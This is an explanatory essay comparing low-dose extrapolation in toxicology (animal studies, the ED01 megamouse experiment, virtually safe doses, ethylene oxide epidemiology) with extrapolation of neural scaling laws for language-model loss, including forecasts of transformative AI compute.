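# What dose-response science teaches about extrapolating neural scaling laws

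## Dose-response curves and neural scaling laws

A dose-response curve is a fitted relation between the amount of an exposure, such as a chemical or ionising radiation, and the frequency or size of a health effect. A neural scaling law is a fitted relation between the resources used to train an AI model and the model's error at predicting text. Researchers use both curves largely to estimate values that nobody has measured. Toxicologists give animals large doses and use the results to estimate the harm from the far smaller doses in drinking water or workplace air. AI developers train small models and use the results to estimate how well a model trained with hundreds or thousands of times more computation will predict text.

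The argument over low doses is more than sixty years old. The people involved had to work out what a curve can establish beyond the data it was fitted to, and scaling laws now raise the same problem.

### A dose-response experiment

In a typical animal study, researchers divide the animals at random into groups. The control group receives a dose of zero, and each of the other groups receives a fixed daily dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. After a set period, the researchers count the animals in each group that show the effect, say a liver tumour. The share of animals with the effect at dose d is written P(d). Some animals in the control group will have tumours too, and their share, P(0), is the background rate.

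Toxicologists often express the harm done by a dose as extra risk:

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

The numerator subtracts the tumours that would have appeared without the dose. The denominator is the share of animals that would have stayed tumour-free without the dose, since only they can get a tumour because of it. If every animal at some dose develops a tumour, extra risk is 1, whatever the background rate.

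The National Research Council's *Assessing the Human Health Risks of Trichloroethylene* (2006), a review of a US government assessment of an industrial solvent, has a small made-up example with doses of 0, 100, 200 and 300 mg/kg/day and increases over the control group of 0, 8, 14 and 20 percentage points. If each group holds 50 animals and the background rate is 10%, the results look like this:

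| Dose (mg/kg/day) | Animals with tumours, of 50 | P(d) | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10% | 0% |
| 100 | 9 | 18% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 12 | 24% | 15.6% |
| 300 | 15 | 30% | 22.2% |

A statistician then fits a smooth curve through these points, which requires at least three dose groups. The curve gives the risk at a chosen dose, or the dose that would produce a chosen risk.

Counts like these are noisy. With 50 animals and a true rate of 10%, chance typically moves the count by about two animals, or four percentage points, so a one-point increase caused by the dose would not be visible. Studies of people have further problems because epidemiologists cannot assign doses, nearly every person has a different exposure, and errors in estimating those exposures can distort the shape of the curve.

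### How a scaling law is measured

The error in a scaling law is the pretraining loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over every token in the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30 nats, so a lower loss means better prediction. The pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

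To measure a scaling law, researchers train models of different sizes with the same training recipe (architecture, data, optimiser and rules for choosing settings). They record each model's loss and its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. The researchers then plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

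Each point on the plot should be the best run that its budget allows, but that run is hard to find. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They saw no law with 4 combinations of settings per scale, and with 16 the points were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64 a law emerged but extrapolated poorly, and they got an accurate one only with 256. Poor tuning can only push a point upwards, whereas chance can push an animal count either way. Once the tuning is good, the measurement is very precise by the standards of toxicology. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting point at roughly 0.02 nats.

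The usual equation for the fitted line is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the irreducible loss, which L approaches as compute grows without limit. The amplitude A sets how far L is above E at a given compute budget, and the exponent α sets how fast that gap shrinks as the budget grows. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets E as an estimate of the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. According to *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), the leading AI developers rely almost exclusively on power laws in compute alone to project the performance of their largest training runs.

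The distance above the floor, L − E, is the excess loss. It follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) states that a tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−α). With E = 1.82, α = 0.18 and A = 2,950, which are close to published values, the excess loss at 10^21 FLOP is 0.49 and the total loss is 2.31. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess by 10^(−0.18), or 0.66, which brings it to 0.32 and the total to 2.14. The next tenfold increase removes only another 0.11. Halving the excess loss takes about 47 times as much compute.

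A developer with a fixed budget must also decide whether to spend it on a larger model or on more text. For that purpose the equation has a version with two variables, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. A and α have different values here than in the compute equation. Kaplan and colleagues had found separate power laws in parameters, data and compute, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that most of any extra budget should go into larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the equation above to more than 400 training runs and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

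The two versions agree. Compute is proportional to N times D, and Lourie and colleagues show that if a developer splits each compute budget optimally between N and D, the two penalties together shrink as a single power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α+β).

### Beyond the observed range

The observed range is the span of doses or compute that the data cover. The extrapolation factor is the ratio between the predicted point and the nearest end of that range. In one analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues used nine compute budgets from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP to project the best model size for 5.76×10^23 FLOP, the budget of an earlier model called Gopher, which gives an extrapolation factor of 192. In the animal example, an estimate at 0.1 mg/kg/day has an extrapolation factor of 1,000 below the lowest tested dose.

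Toxicologists extrapolate because regulators have to set exposure limits for risks too small to measure directly. The National Research Council gives the example of finding the dose that corresponds to an excess cancer risk of one in a million. No laboratory could keep enough animals to observe such a risk.

For AI developers the obstacle is cost. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that it is usually feasible to train a very large model only once, so developers have to get its size and settings right beforehand. OpenAI gave a similar reason in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), saying that extensive tuning was not feasible at that scale. The company fitted a curve with a floor to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code with high accuracy. Forecasters outside the companies use loss trends to judge how capable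 future AI systems will be, so they also have to estimate downstream performance, a model's score on actual tasks, from its loss. They do not always have a scaling law to work from. For example, a chart of base-model losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 plots them against date, and Raschka wished for the same plot against training FLOP.

Any such projection can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. The first is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about an equation's constants, assuming the equation is right. More data reduce it, and standard statistics can measure it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a published figure and refitted the same two-variable equation. Their estimate of the floor was 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, against the original 1.69. The original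 team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early, so the gap came from a mistake and was larger than sampling noise would produce. It still shows how a modest change in the constants affects predictions far beyond the data. At 10^21 FLOP, within the range of the data, the best achievable loss is 2.30 nats with the old constants and 2.31 with the new. At 10^26 FLOP, the figures are 1.79 and 1.88. The gap grows from 0.01 to nearly 0.09, about half the loss reduction from a tenfold increase in compute in the worked example.

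Model-form uncertainty is uncertainty about which equation is right. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports two power-law fits to losses that span about ten orders of magnitude of compute, up to GPT-4's. The exponent was 0.067 without a floor on the loss and 0.120 with one. The fit with a floor was far better, so these data were enough to choose between the two equations. Data are not always enough. Kaplan and colleagues fitted eight orders of magnitude of compute without a floor, using smaller models whose losses apparently lay well above any floor.

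Toxicologists face the same difficulty when several S-shaped curves fit an animal study about equally well. Testing more animals at 100 mg/kg/day would give better estimates of each curve's constants, but it wouldn't show which curve holds at 0.1 mg/kg/day. Regulators have often dealt with this by adopting a convention, such as the linear no-threshold model, which makes added risk proportional to dose all the way down to zero.

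Published uncertainty bands often cover only uncertainty in the fitted constants. Zhao and Ren's forecast band widens with distance from the data, and they label it "conditional on the floor and power-law model". If the true curve has another shape, the band isn't guaranteed to contain it, however wide the band grows.

### A measured end and an estimated end

The comparison between the fields is least exact at the far end of the curve. Toxicologists extrapolate down towards zero dose, where the control group supplies a measured value. In the table, there are no data between zero and 100 mg/kg/day, but there are measurements at both doses. Because low doses lie between measured points, the National Research Council's committee remarked in a footnote that "interpolation" would be a more accurate word for what its field calls extrapolation to low doses. If risk never falls as the dose rises,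 the tumour rate at 0.1 mg/kg/day has to lie between the control group's rate and the rate at 100.

The control group keeps the estimated tumour rate from going far wrong, but only within limits. Five tumours in 50 animals are compatible with a true background rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Even knowing that the tumour rate lies between 10% and 18% doesn't help a regulator concerned with one extra case in a million. The control group doesn't determine the shape of the curve just above zero, so the estimated extra risk could be wrong by a factor of a thousand while the total tumour rate stays within that range.

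Scaling laws are extrapolated to larger amounts of compute, and compute has no maximum at which anyone could train a control model. The floor of the loss, E, takes the place of the background rate and is estimated in the same fit as the rest of the curve. Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that loss must level off above zero because natural language is never fully predictable, but of the minimum itself they wrote "We do not know". Later estimates are still extrapolations. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, extrapolated from the losses of publicly released models, while the best loss that any of the models achieved under the same conditions was 0.638. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same equation to several independent samples of 128 runs each, and the curves agreed well near the data but their floors varied greatly. They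 warn that comparing two model designs by extrapolating their curves far enough amounts to comparing two estimates of the floor, which are unreliable until the loss starts to level off.

The extrapolation factor does not reflect this difference. Measured as a ratio, zero dose is infinitely far from any dose group, even when the experiment includes a zero-dose control group.

An unanchored curve can still forecast well over a moderate distance. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle-physics data, fitted a law to runs of up to 3×10^18 FLOP and then tested it on five larger models, the largest trained with 113 times as much compute. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at worst. Errors look small as percentages of total loss, though, because the floor makes up most of the total. In the worked example above, an error of 1% at 10^22 FLOP is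 0.02 nats, which is almost 7% of the excess loss, the only part that more compute can reduce.

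## How far a projection reaches beyond its data

Orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, are the natural unit for how far a projection reaches beyond its data. An extrapolation factor of 1,000 is three orders of magnitude, and Hoffmann and colleagues' factor of 192 is 2.3. Under the standard formula in statistics textbooks, a forecast's uncertainty grows surprisingly slowly with this distance.

### The prediction error of a straight line

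Suppose researchers know the floor E and have measured n training runs. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a run's compute and y the base-10 logarithm of its excess loss. A power law then becomes a straight line, and each run misses the line by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The best-fitting line passes through the average point (x̄, ȳ), so its prediction at a new amount of compute x* is

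ŷ* = ȳ + b̂·(x* − x̄)

where b̂ is the estimated slope. Three independent errors separate this prediction from the result of the new run:

- The average ȳ has a variance of σ²/n.
- The slope has a variance of σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the runs from x̄. The distance x* − x̄ multiplies the error in the slope.
- The new run has its own scatter, with variance σ².

Adding the variances and taking the square root gives

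prediction error = σ·√(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

Only the last term depends on distance from the data. Far from the data, each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to the error.

Take nine runs spaced evenly from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, with a scatter of 0.005, which is about 1.2% of the excess loss. Here x̄ is 20 and Sxx is 15. At 10^23 FLOP the square root is 1.31 and the prediction error is 0.0065. With nine points and two estimated constants, a 95% band extends 2.36 times that far on each side, or about 4% of the excess loss. The same calculation at greater distances gives these bands:

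| Predicted compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude beyond the largest run | 95% band, as a share of excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1 | ±3.6% |
| 10^24 | 2 | ±4.1% |
| 10^26 | 4 | ±5.2% |
| 10^28 | 6 | ±6.5% |
| 10^41 | 19 | ±16% |

Taken literally, the formula forecasts loss in nats more precisely a million times beyond the data than ten times beyond it. With the constants of the earlier worked example (E = 1.82, α = 0.18, A = 2,950), the band is ±0.008 nats at 10^23 FLOP but only ±0.002 at 10^28, because little excess loss remains by then.

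The projection's uncertainty band is implausibly narrow because the derivation assumed a straight line and a known floor, and the formula has no term for the chance that either is wrong. Zhao and Ren point out that estimating the floor adds uncertainty that is coupled to the slope and the amplitude.

A small error in the floor can make the forecast badly wrong. Suppose the researchers put the floor at 1.79 when it is really 1.82, a mistake of one standard error in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. The nine points then follow a slight curve, but all lie within 0.004 of the best straight line, which is within the scatter. Extended to 10^28 FLOP, that line predicts a loss of 1.822 when the true value is 1.847, an error more than ten times the half-width of the band. A wrong equation could cause a larger error. Zhao and Ren recommend leaving the larger pilot runs out of the fit and checking whether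 the errors drift in one direction, but this tests the equation only up to the largest run.

### Eight billion mice

Toxicologists often cannot test a projection the way a larger training run tests a scaling law. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science*, proposed the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that scientists can state in scientific terms but cannot answer. His first example was the effect of weak radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate. If the response is linear, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by half a percent. Weinberg calculated that testing this directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%.

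The numbers are so large because the sample needed is proportional to the inverse square of the dose, a rule that the statistician Charles Land set out in 1980. If the added risk is proportional to the dose d, the number of added cases among n people or animals is proportional to n·d, while chance variation in the background cases is proportional to √n. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore proportional to d·√n, which stays constant as the dose falls only if n grows as 1/d². *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003), which Land co-wrote, illustrates the rule with people. If 500 people are enough to measure the effect of 1,000 millisieverts, then 100 millisieverts requires 50,000 and 10 millisieverts about 5 million. A return flight between New York and London gives about 0.1 millisieverts, for which the same rule requires 50 billion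 people.

Weinberg's own figures roughly follow this inverse-square rule. In a footnote, he considers raising the dose about thirtyfold, to 5 rem, to imitate what a woman might receive over her child-bearing years. This reduces the number of mice required from 8 billion to about 10 million, close to the 9 million given by dividing 8 billion by 30².

An experiment of that size would still not prove a dose harmless. Weinberg observed that if it found no effect, researchers could state only a probability that there was none. Brenner and colleagues similarly note that the lack of a direct risk estimate for people below 5 millisieverts implies nothing about whether a risk exists there. Both camps accept this limit. *Thresholds for Carcinogens* (Wilson, 1996), begun at the chemical company Monsanto, argues that every carcinogen probably has a threshold but accepts that no direct test can settle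 whether one exists. Wilson notes that yearly death rates for most cancers vary by at least 2 to 3%, so a chemical could cause thousands of deaths without anyone detecting them.

### The megamouse experiment

The US National Center for Toxicological Research went further than anyone before it in trying to measure the low end of a dose-response curve for a chemical carcinogen. Its study used 24,192 female mice in 81 treatment groups, according to *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012). The mice ate diets containing 0, 30, 35, 45, 60, 75, 100 or 150 parts per million (ppm) of the carcinogen 2-acetylaminofluorene (2-AAF). The researchers counted tumours in mice killed at set times, up to 33 months into the study, and in mice that died or fell gravely ill.

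The official name, ED01, stands for the effective dose that adds one percentage point to the tumour rate. Ordinary studies of the time could detect increases no smaller than about 4 to 6 points. The researchers set out to estimate this dose precisely, not to look for a threshold.

Liver tumours appeared late, and their frequency rose almost in a straight line with dose. Bladder tumours appeared early and rose steeply at high doses, but below 60 ppm there were too few to model how they developed over time. *Dose and time responses models for the incidence of bladder and liver neoplasms* (Farmer, Kodell and colleagues, 1980) concluded that the liver data strongly supported the no-threshold theory and that the bladder data did not contradict it.

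The Society of Toxicology thought the center's conclusions owed more to regulatory politics than to science. It appointed a task force of toxicologists, pathologists and statisticians to re-examine the data. Their main complaint was that the center had not properly accounted for when each tumour appeared. A tumour at 18 months and one at 33 months are different evidence about a dose, even if both count as one tumour. The bladder data looked linear without time as a factor, but using an equation that included it, the task force found that the curve was clearly not a straight line and that 2-AAF had no effect on bladder tumours below 60 ppm.

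The original team disputed nearly every point. In *Response to the society of toxicology task force re-examination*, Kodell, Gaylor and colleagues (1983) replied that it was the task force that had handled time badly, and that the task force's preferred equation fitted less well than it had thought. The task force had also suspected that low doses protected mice against bladder tumours. According to Kodell and colleagues, this apparent protection came from a model that predicted more bladder tumours in the control group than the control mice had. If so, any low-dose group would have looked healthy by comparison.

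The bladder data could not settle the dispute in either side's favour. Purchase and Auton, whose review Idahosa-Taylor summarises, later calculated that the 30 ppm group would have needed 27,000 mice for its small increase in bladder tumours to be statistically significant, even if the background rate were known exactly. The whole experiment had used fewer mice than that. Purchase and Auton also found that a threshold seemed to stand out when they plotted the results with only the dose on a logarithmic scale, but was less evident when both axes were logarithmic.

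Another toxicologist, Waddell, extended the dose axis of the first kind of plot down to a single molecule per kilogram of body weight per day. The re-plotted data appeared to show thresholds for both organs at around 10^19 molecules. On such an axis, though, even a straight dose-response line looks flat for most of its length and then rises steeply. Crump and Clewell called the analysis highly flawed, and Lutz objected that it left out the control group. Waddell rejected the criticisms.

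All of ED01's non-zero doses lie within a factor of five of each other, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The extra mice improved precision within that range but did little to extend the data to lower doses. If risk is proportional to dose, detecting an increase of 1 percentage point instead of 5 also lowers the detectable dose by 0.7 orders of magnitude, and a regulator interested in a risk of one in a million must still extrapolate across four more. Even so, few other chemical data sets are rich enough for comparing models, which is why *A general dose-response relationship for chronic chemical and other health stressors* (2019) used ED01.

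Bailey and colleagues later got further by using rainbow trout, which are cheaper to keep and rarely develop liver cancer without exposure. They gave 40,800 trout the carcinogen dibenzo[a,l]pyrene and could detect a tumour rate of 0.02%. This left less than three orders of magnitude to the dose for a one-in-a-million risk, whereas the standard regulatory method, which draws a straight line down from a 10% risk, requires extrapolating over five. The tumour rate fell faster than the dose, and the standard method was 500 to 1,500 times more cautious than the curves that fitted the trout data. However, this result applies to one chemical in one species, and the last three orders of magnitude are still an extrapolation.

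### When the next run is a test

Weinberg also wrote about engineering, where people can resolve an uncertain extrapolation by building and testing a full-size version. Engineers do this for a jet engine but can't for the Aswan Dam. Large language models are like the dam in being very expensive, but companies train them anyway because they want to use them, and then learn whether the forecast was right.

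A scaling law's projection is also much easier to test at a given distance beyond its data. By Land's rule, measuring the effect of a dose ten times lower takes a hundred times as many animals. Testing a scaling law at ten times the compute usually requires only one run, and therefore only ten times the compute, because chance differences in loss between runs are only about 0.02 nats.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, carried out one of the more demanding tests with published numbers. They wanted a law that would also hold for over-trained models, which are smaller than the best size for their compute budget and see more text, so that they cost less to run afterwards. If M is the number of training tokens per parameter, their equation is

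L(C,M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

The constants a, b and η come from the fit. For any fixed M this is the usual power law with a floor, and changing M shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without altering its slope. The paper fits the equation to five small runs, the largest with 411 million parameters and about 2×10^19 FLOP, and uses it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the measured loss. According to the paper, the larger runs took 300 times more compute than all the fitting runs together. They took about 370 and 280 times as much compute, respectively, as the largest fitting run.

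Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) extrapolates further but tests its projection less directly. Meta used runs of up to 10^22 FLOP to choose the size of a model that it trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP. It also predicted the model's loss on the correct answers to a set of school science questions, and used that loss to predict the model's score. The actual score was slightly higher than predicted.

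| Forecast | Extrapolation factor | Orders of magnitude | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), loss on OpenAI's own code | about 10,000 | 4.0 | "high accuracy", no percentage |
| Llama 3 (2024), loss on answers to science questions | 3,800 | 3.6 | score slightly underestimated, no percentage for the loss |
| Gadre and colleagues (2025), 1.4 billion parameters | about 370 | 2.6 | 0.7% of total loss |
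| Gadre and colleagues (2025), 6.9 billion parameters | about 280 | 2.4 | 0.7% of total loss |
| *Predict before you train* (2026), particle-physics data | up to 113 | up to 2.1 | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at worst |

This is a good record, one that most toxicologists would envy. If the floor made up the same share of total loss as in the worked example, an error of 0.7% in total loss would be about 4% of the excess loss. That is close to what the straight-line formula gives at two orders of magnitude, so assuming a fixed equation added little visible error over this distance.

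The record has weaknesses, however. The forecasts with a percentage attached all stop short of three orders of magnitude, and the two longer ones come from companies, which chose what to publish and have little reason to report a failed forecast. OpenAI says it made its GPT-4 prediction shortly after the run began and without using partial results, which makes it a real forecast. Gadre and colleagues tested their law on models that they trained for the same study. To choose their small configurations, they searched over 435 models, kept those with the best loss for their compute, dropped a group that did better than the trend, and picked four that followed it closely. This is sensible practice for a developer, but it means that the 0.7% was obtained with configurations selected for following the trend.

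A forecast can also go beyond its data in ways that an extrapolation factor in FLOP doesn't measure, such as a change in the evaluation text or in the number of training tokens per parameter. When Gadre and colleagues used models trained on filtered English web pages to predict loss on computer code, the errors were often high, although predictions for German text were good. Models trained on only five tokens per parameter also deviated from the trend.

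### Projections over many more orders of magnitude

Some well-known forecasts of AI progress depend on far longer projections. Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used several biological quantities as reference points. The smallest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP. The largest was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. The estimates between these two were for a neural network comparable to the brain, and Cotra used scaling results to work out how much training data a network that large would need.

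The largest language model at the time, GPT-3, had taken about 3×10^23 FLOP to train. The estimate for a brain's lifetime was only about three times larger, while the estimate for evolution was more than seventeen orders of magnitude larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the biological figures are little help in predicting when AI will arrive. Two years after the report, Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. The breadth of the original range is a strength, because it at least shows a disagreement that a fitted line would have hidden.

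*The Direct Approach* (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, relies on a loss curve much more heavily. In its argument, an ideal judge reads a text and weighs, token by token, whether a person or a model wrote it. If the fitted floor is the true entropy of human text, the evidence the judge gains per token equals, on average, the model's excess loss. Reaching odds of ten to one takes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of evidence. At an excess loss of 0.49 nats per token, the value at 10^21 FLOP in the worked example, the judge needs about five tokens. If the judge couldn't tell a model's text from a person's over the length of a scientific paper, the model could presumably do much of the work of writing one. The compute at which the curve predicts such a model therefore serves as an upper bound on what transformative AI requires.

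In the worked example, the excess loss must fall to 0.00023 nats before the ideal judge needs 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a paper. The curve reaches that value at about 3×10^39 FLOP, eighteen orders of magnitude beyond the largest of the nine budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues used. *The Direct Approach* allows for real readers being worse than an ideal judge. If people need fifty times as much text, the compute estimate drops to about 10^30 FLOP, so this one uncertain number changes the result by more than nine orders of magnitude.

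Uncertainty about the floor is a worse problem. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the floor's standard error is 0.03 nats, about 130 times the excess loss in the first calculation and more than twice the excess loss in the second. Data of this kind can't establish when a model's excess loss will become that small, even if the power law continues to hold.

Developers have since made part of this range testable. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, including the reinforcement learning that followed pretraining. The largest run by late 2026 is presumably at least that size, though companies rarely publish how much compute they use. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take twenty times as much compute as Grok 4, so a forecast for that scale may be testable within years. A forecast for 10^41 FLOP is trans-scientific in Weinberg's sense, since the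 run would take 200 trillion times as much compute as Grok 4.

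## Curves that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

In toxicology, choosing a different equation can change an estimated safe dose by a factor of several thousand, even when the equations fit the animal data about equally well. Regulators faced this model-form uncertainty once they began using fitted curves to set limits on carcinogens.

### The virtually safe dose

In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Idahosa-Taylor traces the main alternative to Mantel and Bryan, two researchers at the US National Cancer Institute. In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), they argued that no experiment can demonstrate absolute safety, so regulators should pick a risk small enough to ignore and estimate the dose that produces it. They suggested a risk of 1 in 100 million. Toxicologists came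 to call the corresponding dose the virtually safe dose. Directly confirming a risk that low, with 99% assurance, would take about 460 million mice, all tumour-free.

Mantel and Bryan's method calculates a safe dose from an experiment of ordinary size. If none of 100 mice develops a tumour at the tested dose, they take 4.5% as the upper limit on the risk, because a true risk of 4.5% would still produce this result 1% of the time (0.955^100 is about 0.01). They then convert this limit and their target risk of 1 in 100 million into distances below the centre of a bell curve. 4.5% of the curve lies more than 1.695 standard deviations below the centre, and 1 in 100 million of it lies more than 5.612 below. They assume that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk down by one standard deviation on this scale, so the dose must fall by the difference, 3.917 orders of magnitude, to 1/8,300 of the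 tested dose. With 1,000 tumour-free mice the safe dose is 1/1,000 of the tested dose, and with only ten it is 1/190,000, which gives manufacturers a reason to test more animals.

Mantel and Bryan chose a slope of one standard deviation per tenfold change in dose to be cautious. Typical slopes were about 3 for antibiotics and 10 to 50 or more for fast-acting poisons. Their method does not underestimate risk as long as the true slope averages at least 1 between the tested dose and the safe one, but nobody can check this. If risk is proportional to dose, the condition fails. Getting from a 1% risk to 1 in 100 million then takes a millionfold cut in dose, but their method cuts it only about 1,900-fold, which permits a dose about 500 times too high. Idahosa-Taylor also reports the objection that no mechanistic model of cancer leads to a curve of this shape.

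### Five equations fitted to one experiment

Toxicologists have mostly used a few standard equations. In the table below, P(d) is the probability that a dose d causes a tumour in an animal that would otherwise have had none. If background tumours arise independently of the dose, P(d) equals the extra risk defined earlier. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a bell curve that lies to the left of the point z standard deviations above its centre.

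| Equation | P(d) | Behaviour near zero dose |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 1 − exp(−λd) | proportional to d |
| Multistage | 1 − exp(−(b₁d + b₂d² + …)) | proportional to d, unless b₁ is zero |
| Weibull | 1 − exp(−a·d^b) | proportional to d^b |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·ln d))) | proportional to d^b |
| Probit | Φ(a + b·ln d) | falls faster than any power of d |

The one-hit equation assumes that a single event, such as one particle striking a cell, can start a tumour. In the multistage equation, a cell must first go through several changes, and the dose can speed up each of them. The logistic and probit equations assume that every animal has its own tolerance and gets a tumour only when the dose exceeds it.

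IARC's *Model Fitting*, a chapter on the statistics of animal experiments from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, includes an experiment that shows how much the choice matters. Researchers fed mice the insecticide dieldrin for life. Liver tumours appeared in 17 of 156 control mice, 11 of 60 mice at 1.25 parts per million (ppm), 25 of 58 at 2.5 ppm and 44 of 60 at 5 ppm. IARC fits the Weibull equation by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the constants that make the observed counts most probable. Fitting the other equations to the same counts in the same way, with two terms in the multistage equation, gives these results:

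| | 0 ppm | 1.25 ppm | 2.5 ppm | 5 ppm | Dose for an extra risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10.9% | 18.3% | 43.1% | 73.3% | |
| One-hit | 9.8% | 29.3% | 44.6% | 66.0% | 0.000005 ppm |
| Multistage | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.9% | 74.6% | 0.00002 ppm |
| Weibull | 10.6% | 21.0% | 39.5% | 74.0% | 0.001 ppm |
| Logistic | 10.7% | 19.7% | 41.4% | 74.1% | 0.007 ppm |
| Probit | 10.8% | 19.1% | 41.9% | 73.8% | 0.1 ppm |

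The one-hit equation fits visibly worse than the other four, although a standard test does not quite reject it. Those four agree to within about three percentage points at every tested dose, which is less than the five or six points that chance alone typically adds to or subtracts from the result for a group of 60 mice. Yet the virtually safe doses calculated from these four equations differ by a factor of about 5,000.

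Most of this spread comes from how each curve behaves near zero. Reducing a risk from 10% to one in a million is a 100,000-fold drop. If risk is proportional to dose, the dose must fall by the same factor. With IARC's estimated Weibull exponent of 1.66, the dose has to fall only about 1,000-fold, and with the logistic exponent of about 2.2, less than 200-fold.

Larger experiments do not remove the problem. IARC also describes five equations, including the multistage, Weibull, logistic and probit, used to extrapolate from the liver tumours in ED01, the large "megamouse" experiment. Their virtually safe doses spanned several orders of magnitude. Choosing the best-fitting equation is not reliable either. Statisticians simulated experiments with 50 animals per dose, using eight standard equations to generate the data. When they chose by a common measure of fit, they found the correct equation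 about 19% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking at random.

Curves that fit the same data can disagree even at the lowest tested dose. In 1993, a National Academies committee examined animal data for benzo[a]pyrene, a carcinogen found in soot, and the insecticide chlordane. The data were compatible with both no added cancer risk at the lowest dose and an added risk of 2% to 6%. The committee concluded that assumptions about how the dose affects cells would determine the shape of the curve at low doses, and that the way to narrow the uncertainty was to measure cell division and transformation.

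### Ethylene oxide and breast cancer

Studies of people leave similar room for disagreement. Epidemiologists studied 5,138 women who had worked with ethylene oxide, a gas that manufacturers use to sterilise medical supplies. Of these women, 232 had developed breast cancer. The epidemiologists calculated each woman's cumulative exposure x in ppm-days, leaving out the most recent 15 years, and estimated the relative risk, the cancer rate at a given exposure divided by the rate without exposure. The relative risk tended to rise with exposure and then level off, a common pattern in studies of workers.

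The epidemiologists fitted five equations and used each to find the constant lifetime concentration that would cause 1% excess risk of breast cancer. The table also shows the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower for a better fit and includes a penalty for each extra constant.

| Relative risk | AIC | Concentration for 1% excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 1 + βx | 1952.3 | 0.0400 ppm |
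| Linear-exponential, 1 + β₁x·exp(β₂x) | 1951.8 | 0.0113 ppm |
| Two straight pieces that join at 5,800 ppm-days | 1950.9 | 0.0100 ppm |
| Square root, 1 + β√x | 1949.5 | 0.0016 ppm |
| Based on the logarithm of x | 1954.3 | 0.00005 ppm |

The scores are all within five points of each other, but the concentrations differ by a factor of 800. The square-root equation has the best score, and its concentration is 25 times lower than the straight line's.

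The women's estimated workplace exposures ranged from 0.05 to 77 ppm, so all five concentrations are below the lowest exposure. When the epidemiologists left out the top 5% of exposures, which were the data furthest from these concentrations, the straight line became steeper and its estimate halved from 0.040 to 0.020 ppm.

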